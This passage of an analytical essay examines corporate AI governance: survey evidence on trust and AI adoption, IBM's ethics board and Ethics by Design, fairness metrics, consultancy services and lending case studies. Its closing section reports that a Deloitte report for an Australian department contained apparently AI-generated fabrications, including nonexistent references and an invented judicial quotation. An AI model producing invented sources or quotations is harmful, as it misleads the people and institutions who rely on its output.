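The economic route does contain a good argument for Mantas. Bevilacqua and colleagues point out that removing bias can bring in customers whom a company used to miss. If the older applicants in Mantas's loan example would have repaid, the lender has been refusing profitable business, and it gains from correcting the program even if nobody discovers the bias. This argument works only where the bias loses the company money. If older borrowers were slightly less profitable, perhaps because they took smaller loans, treating them fairly would cost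 the lender money.

### Trust and the use of AI

In 2025 IBM repeated Mantas's claim about adoption almost word for word: "AI that is not trusted does not get used". Its evidence is that 56 percent of organisations named explainability, ethics, bias or trust as key barriers to adopting AI. That figure combines four concerns, and a barrier can slow adoption without preventing it. In a separate IBM survey, 75 percent of executives named the lack of a comprehensive external regulatory framework as a key barrier. Many executives seem to be waiting for regulation, whereas Mantas wanted companies to govern themselves before the law required it.

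*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between trust and use on a much larger scale, surveying 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne, where the researchers work, and KPMG, which sells advice on AI, funded the study. People who trusted AI more also used it more. The correlation was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so trust statistically accounts for about 23 percent of the variation in use. That link is substantial, but young people and people with AI training also tend to both trust AI more and use it more.

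In 17 of the countries, the researchers could compare the results with a survey from late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT.

| Average across 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People who see AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| People willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| People worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |
| Employees who say their organisation uses AI | 34% | 71% |

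Trust fell while use rose. This is compatible with the correlation between trust and use, because people who trust AI can be its heaviest users at any given time even as better and cheaper tools draw in people who doubt it. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed different people in each of the two years, so the comparison can't show that any one person came to trust AI less and use it more. Use might have grown faster if trust had held up, but Mantas's rule that people don't use what they distrust is still too strong.

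The reasons people give for avoiding AI also count against the idea that trust drives adoption. In the Melbourne study, 27 percent of employees never deliberately used AI at work. Of these, 58 percent said it was not helpful or not needed for their job, and only 12 percent, or about 3 percent of all employees, said they did not trust it. Non-users cited distrust more often in some rich countries, including the United States and Australia, where 15 to 20 percent did so. Some of the 19 percent of non-users who preferred to work without AI may also have distrusted it.

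Many people who do use AI rely on it too much. Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said AI had caused mistakes in their work. Employers would gain more from teaching them when to doubt AI than from persuading them to trust it.

People also seem to judge AI's usefulness separately from its ethics. Sixty-five percent believed AI could provide accurate and helpful output, but only 52 percent believed it was safe and ethically sound. If people use AI because they believe it is accurate and helpful, a company could win users with a capable system while neglecting safety and ethics.

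One result from Gillespie and colleagues supports Mantas's argument. In their statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust was the combined belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate and that organisations will develop and use AI in the public interest. Good governance might therefore raise trust. However, 83 percent of people were not aware of any law or policy on AI in their own country, so most can't have been judging the safeguards from knowledge.

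Newer European data show a similar pattern. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* reports that in early 2026, 69 percent of existing users said they had increased their use over the past year, while 39 percent of respondents named privacy or data protection as a barrier to using the tools more. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 64 percent of people who did not use generative AI in 2025 felt no need to, the most common reason given.

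Companies also give practical reasons for not using AI. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that 3.4 percent of large EU companies cited ethical considerations and 10.3 percent cited a lack of expertise. Both figures are low because they are shares of all large companies, including those that already use AI. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, covers only EU companies that had considered AI but did not use it. Of these, 70 percent lacked expertise, 54 percent were unsure about the law and 53 percent worried about breaching data protection and privacy. Privacy is one of IBM's five requirements for trustworthy AI, so the 53 percent figure is better evidence for Mantas than the 3.4 percent who cited ethics.

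IBM's 56 percent can be reconciled with these results. The executives it surveyed could estimate their profits from AI, so most of their companies must already have been using it, and their answers probably describe the difficulty of using it more widely. A bank may let a chatbot draft its emails but hesitate to let a program approve its loans. Mantas said in 2019 that opacity matters more as the stakes rise, and the link between trust and adoption is likely to be strongest in high-stakes uses.

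### What customers reward

Mantas's point about reputation holds only if customers notice how a company uses AI and act on it. In July 2021 IBM asked 14,526 adults to grade different types of organisation for their responsible use of technology such as AI. Hardware and software firms did best, with 56 percent of people giving them an A or B. The share was 43 percent for social media platforms, 41 percent for banks, 35 percent for insurers and 34 percent for retailers.

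Social media platforms scored above insurers and retailers, even though IBM describes the platforms as "frequently maligned in the press". People may have been grading how familiar or enjoyable a company's technology was, since they could hardly inspect how an insurer sets its prices. Bad publicity may have lowered the platforms' scores, but after years of it they still scored above industries with far fewer public scandals about technology. A single misstep may therefore do less lasting damage than Mantas feared.

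Asking people what they would pay is not much help, because their answers can be hard to believe. The 2022 IBM report cites an earlier survey in which 43 percent of consumers said they would pay more than double the normal price for sustainable and environmentally responsible brands.

Experiments that make people give something up are more informative. *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green Artificial Intelligence* (Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert, 2022) describes one in which more than 1,000 people in Germany chose repeatedly between personal AI assistants with different features and prices. People valued an assistant that could explain itself, but a small extra cost cancelled out the appeal. The choices were hypothetical, so real buyers might pay even less.

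Certification might make careful companies easier to recognise. In experiments, a simple label certifying an AI system as trustworthy made people trust the system more and say they were more willing to use it, in both low- and high-stakes settings. The label also reduced their trust in systems without one, so certified companies might win customers from their rivals. But the participants were responding to the label rather than the quality of the system, so a fair lender would benefit from a label only if the certifier refused one to the lender that marks down pensioners.

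## How companies and consultancies put AI governance into practice

To deserve a label for trustworthy AI, a lender would need people who examine its programs and have the power to stop them. IBM has such an arrangement for its own AI and sells similar ones to clients.

### IBM's AI ethics board

In 2021 IBM's AI ethics board had about 20 members, all department leaders, according to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). Its co-chairs were Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy officer, and Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics. In a review of the board's first five years, IBM (2024) quoted members who run the company's sustainability work, social responsibility programmes and product management for its AI software. Mantas was also a member, according to IBM, although the biographies for his other posts don't mention it. The board is now called the IBM Responsible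 Technology Board.

Each IBM business unit has a "focal point", an employee trained in AI ethics who is the first to review a proposed use of AI. The focal point asks what data the developers used, who will use the system and where, and whether someone could use it for a second, harmful purpose. The focal point then sets conditions for simpler cases and sends harder ones to the board. A committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the board and, according to IBM, helps decide how much risk the company will accept.

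The board's 20 executives could hardly oversee a company that had more than 345,000 employees in 2021 without focal points. But the board may never hear of a problem that a focal point misses or plays down. Focal points work for the units whose products they assess, so they could face the same pressure as the ethics staff who told researchers they could advise product teams but not stop a launch.

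The board has more power on paper. It can "enforce its decisions", according to the 2022 report from the IBM Institute for Business Value, and its authority covers IBM's own AI, client projects, dealings with business partners and internal uses such as hiring and pay. It is known to have refused one client, which asked IBM early in the COVID-19 pandemic to adapt facial recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. The board declined because people could do these checks by hand without storing photos in a database, which would intrude less on privacy.

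IBM's board probably gave up little by refusing this work, because the company was already leaving the facial recognition business. IBM had stopped selling developers access to its face-detection tool in September 2019, according to Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020). Meyer (2020) reported in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* that the company gave up general-purpose facial recognition altogether in June 2020. Reuters puts that withdrawal six months after the board's decision, but the pandemic was only a few months old by June, so the gap must have been shorter.

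Reuters also describes a more expensive refusal by Google. In 2020 a financial company wanted Google's cloud unit to build an AI to assess people's creditworthiness, a market Google thought could be worth billions of dollars a year. An ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against it, because the system would learn from past lending and could repeat its discrimination. The committee ruled out such deals only until research on bias had advanced far enough. Mantas's loan example involves the same problem, but his 2019 article has no case like this one, in which a company turns down money for an ethical reason.

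Outsiders can't tell whether IBM's board often refuses work. In its five-year review, IBM reports that more than 600 suppliers had received training in technology ethics by the end of 2023, but it doesn't report how many proposals the board had rejected or changed, which would be much better evidence of the board's influence.

### Ethics by Design

Ethics by Design is IBM's method for dealing with ethical problems while a team is building a system, when changes are still easy to make. Mantas, a member of the board he was praising, said he was "especially proud" of the method because it makes AI ethics "not only about technology, but equally human centric".

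IBM published the method as an internal playbook in 2021. That September the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), a case study written with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, presented IBM's approach as one that other organisations could adopt. Green and Lim (2021) report in *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* that all of IBM's business units had to use the method and that the company was training all employees in it. In a summary of the case study, also titled *Responsible Use of Technology*, Ganapini (2021) explains that designers should build IBM's five requirements into a system from the start. They should then keep considering its later effects and possible misuse, and may have to redesign it altogether.

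IBM's researchers also wrote free software for developers. One toolkit, AI Fairness 360, has 70 measures of fairness and 10 methods for reducing bias. A simple measure divides the lower approval rate by the higher, so a result of 1 means the rates are equal. In the lender example, where officers approved 70 percent of applicants in their forties and 30 percent of those in their late sixties, the result is 0.43.

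Another measure compares approval rates only among people who would repay, and the two can conflict. Suppose 80 of every 100 younger applicants and 60 of every 100 older ones would repay, and a perfect program approves exactly those people. It passes the second test because it approves every applicant who would repay, regardless of age. But it scores only 0.75 on the first because it approves older applicants at three-quarters the rate of younger ones. The lender still has to decide which measure matters after the software calculates both.

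IBM's requirements can also conflict with each other. In 2019 it released a million photos of faces to help researchers make facial recognition fairer to different groups. Quartz reports that IBM had taken the photos from Flickr without asking the photographers or the people in them. A project meant to improve fairness disregarded privacy. IBM wrote the Ethics by Design playbook two years later, and a team following it should at least ask where such photos came from.

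Green and Lim work for the two organisations behind the case study, and IBM takes part in several of the Forum's AI projects. Green and Lim describe IBM's training, roles and tools in detail but give no measurements of whether its products became fairer. They say only that ways to measure the successes and failures of companies like IBM might emerge over time.

### What a consultancy sells

A consultancy sells clients a version of this system. The table describes the usual services, with the biased lender as the client.

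| Service | What the consultants do | What it could change at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List every AI system in use or development, with its purpose and owner | Managers learn that the loan program exists and who answers for it |
| Risk assessment | Rate each system by the harm it could do and look for gaps in existing controls | The loan program goes into the high-risk group |
| Policies | Write rules on permitted uses, testing and approval | Nobody may release a credit model without comparing results by age |
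| Review committee | Choose members, set their powers and decide which cases they see | A group outside the loan department can reject the program |
| Training | Teach each group of staff what it needs for its work | Developers learn that a pension can reveal an applicant's age |
| Monitoring software | Install tools that track results and record changes | Staff receive a warning when approval rates diverge |

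Consultants can apply less governance to some AI systems than to others. The IBM Institute for Business Value recommends a light process for uses such as content generation and close oversight for financial decisions and health care.

IBM's monitoring product, watsonx.governance, checks models for bias and for drift, a change in a model's behaviour or accuracy as conditions change. In *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*, Ashoori and Byrd (2026) say IBM also plans agents that automate parts of risk and compliance work. These could make reviews much cheaper, but the client would need to check the agents too.

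A lender could buy all six services and still treat older applicants unfairly. The consultants can recommend giving the committee the power to withdraw a program, but the lender's executives decide whether to do so and how large a difference in approval rates should trigger a warning. The consultants usually get paid for delivering the policies and software, whatever happens to the applicants.

### Two cases from lending

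In its 2022 report, IBM describes how Regions Bank in the United States reorganised its work on AI. Its development teams had worked in isolation, with separate data and inconsistent methods. The bank brought the data together, set up a central analytics group and made ethical oversight part of model development.

Manav Misra, the bank's chief data and analytics officer, wanted oversight staff involved as early as possible. They see the business case, the code and the developers' intentions during every sprint, a short cycle of development work. If they object to a data source in the second week, the developers can replace it in a day or two, but an objection after the model is finished may mean training and testing it again. Misra says the early feedback speeds up development, contrary to the common complaint that ethics slows projects down.

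Reviewers who help shape a model for months may become reluctant to reject it. Risk managers, auditors and government regulators also examine Regions' models, which reduces this danger, but a software company that copied the bank might have no such oversight. IBM says the change produced more trusted AI that helps detect fraud and reduce risk. It gives no figures for errors, bias or development time before and after the change, and its account comes from an interview with two people at the bank and a post by Misra on IBM's own blog.

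In the second case, an unnamed global financial firm reviewed a credit-scoring algorithm it used to price loans. The model had 165 features, or pieces of information about an applicant. For each one, the reviewers asked whether there could be a causal reason for its correlation with the ability to repay. They found no such reason for three features and removed them.

This is good evidence that a review can change a system, which most accounts of AI governance lack, but it is weaker evidence that the system became fair. People are good at thinking up plausible causes, so the other 162 features may have passed too easily. A feature can also have a real causal link to repayment and still put one group at a disadvantage. For example, pension income affects what a borrower can afford, but it also indicates that the borrower is old. The firm could have tested for this by comparing the prices it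 offered to equally reliable borrowers of different ages before and after the change, but IBM reports no such test. IBM also doesn't report whether the change made the model less accurate.

The firm's reasons fit Mantas's argument. The executive who runs its AI governance said reputational risk was "a key factor in justifying positive returns". The investment company Fidelity, another of IBM's cases, says its clients increasingly ask how it uses and governs AI. By contrast, Reggie Townsend, who leads data ethics at the software company SAS, told IBM that sometimes a company has to act "because it's the right action to take". SAS also has a commercial interest, because his team advises its customers on AI governance.

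The credit-scoring, Fidelity and SAS cases come from a project in which researchers from IBM and universities interviewed more than three dozen companies. IBM chose five "origin stories" to publish, and these could be the same even if governance had achieved nothing at the other companies. A bank can learn from the cases how to run a review, and they show that the methods can work in at least some companies. To learn how often the methods succeed, researchers would need to follow every company that tried them, including those that gave up.

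### The World Economic Forum's toolkit for boards

Mantas also helped bring these methods to company directors. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit Helps Companies Protect Society and Their Business* (2020) announced a toolkit of 12 learning modules for boards, which the Forum had developed over a year with more than 100 companies and technology experts. Mantas had told directors to expect the toolkit in a 2019 article for NACD Directorship, where he disclosed his seat on the Forum's Global AI Council. At the launch he called it "a great way for directors to better understand their enhanced responsibilities".

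There is less evidence that Mantas wrote any of the toolkit. Its introduction, the World Economic Forum's *Empowering AI Leadership*, credits fellows from Accenture, BBVA and IBM and names Ana Rollán of BBVA as project lead, but doesn't mention him. The speaker biography that credits him with leading the Forum's first definition of AI governance in the boardroom may refer to his work on the council. Going by the public record, he advised on the toolkit and promoted it but didn't write it.

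The toolkit improves on the questions in Mantas's own article, which were mostly about whether plans and documents existed. In the module on oversight, the World Economic Forum's *Governance*, a company lists its AI activities and records who approves each one, who makes the decision and who only gives "non-binding advice". At the lender, this record would show whether an ethics committee could block the loan program. The company also checks whether its real decisions match the official framework and whether managers' incentives support it.

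### Commercial interest and ethics washing

IBM's 2022 and 2025 reports both open with a page on how IBM can help through its consulting, software and research. IBM ends an article on its ethics board with an offer to prepare clients for the EU's AI Act. John Thomas, a board member who works with IBM's clients, calls the board "a role model and reference" for organisations setting up their own. In an announcement promoting IBM's governance software, Ashoori and Byrd describe responsible AI as "now a business imperative", almost the same words Mantas used in 2022.

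Mantas had his own connections to the research. He was responsible for the IBM Institute for Business Value in 2019, but there is no evidence that he still was in 2022, and he was not one of the three authors of that year's report, which cites him only in a note. IBM's ethics board sponsored the research from 2023 to 2025 that linked ethics spending to higher profits, and he was a member of the board in 2024. Rossi, the board's co-chair, was an author of both reports.

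This makes IBM more likely to publish its successes than its failures, but it doesn't make the advice wrong. A company that has tried a method on its own products may understand it better than an outside critic.

Critics call it ethics washing when a company uses ethics for publicity without changing what it does. In its 2025 report, IBM warns companies against this. Activists told Reuters that internal committees can't be truly independent and that competition limits what they disclose. In its toolkit, the Forum asks whether an ethics board can make decisions "unimpeded by commercial interests". IBM's ethics board would struggle to pass that test, since its members are company executives who answer to IBM's most senior leaders.

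A related criticism is that voluntary ethics can take the place of law. IBM's board reviews products and helps shape public policy, and one member, Roslyn Docktor, says it "educates lawmakers on AI regulation". IBM opposes licensing AI, but it supports the EU's risk-based approach and says companies that create or deploy AI should not be immune from liability. It therefore wants some regulation, but lighter, and a well-run ethics board could still help convince legislators that this is enough.

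Mantas replies that companies can't wait. IBM's board received its mandate in 2019, two years before the EU proposed its AI Act. Companies using AI in those years had to write their own rules or have none. Consultants can also carry a method from one company to another. If early oversight works at a bank, they can help an insurer set it up without repeating the bank's mistakes.

This reply is convincing for new risks, such as agents that act on their own, but less so for lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has restricted age discrimination by American lenders since the 1970s, so a lender could know without an AI law that it should check its program. It still needed an incentive to do so, which regulators with access to its records could have provided.

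Law also protects companies that behave well from competitors that don't. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told Reuters that when companies are asked to accept lower profits for the good of society, they say, "What about our shareholders and our competitors?" Ganapini also argues that companies can be fully trustworthy only with independent oversight and clear legislation. She was working with IBM researchers when she wrote this, and later co-wrote the company's 2025 report, so she had no obvious motive to exaggerate the limits of self-regulation.

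### Deloitte's refund in Australia

Consultancies can fail to govern their own use of AI. In July 2025 Deloitte Australia completed a report for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The report contained errors apparently generated by AI, including references to academic work that does not exist (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). In an enquiry that the department published, a journalist passed on an academic's concerns about "a significant number of errors" and listed works that the report cited.

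Chris Rudge, the academic who found the errors, was most worried about an invented quotation from a judge. He said in AM 920 The Answer's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* that the report was effectively an audit of whether the department was obeying the law, so misstating the law was worse than inventing academic sources. Anyone at Deloitte could have caught the mistake by looking up the judgment.

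Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department in October. According to CFO Dive, it refunded more than A$97,000, or roughly 22 percent, of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. Senator Barbara Pocock said it should have returned everything. One bad report and one success at Regions Bank are too few cases to tell how often consultants make such mistakes or succeed.

Mantas would expect a public failure like this to hurt, and Deloitte did lose money and was embarrassed. But the refund was small for a firm of its size, and the errors were found because an expert could read the report and check its sources, while the lender's older applicants can't read the program that refuses them.
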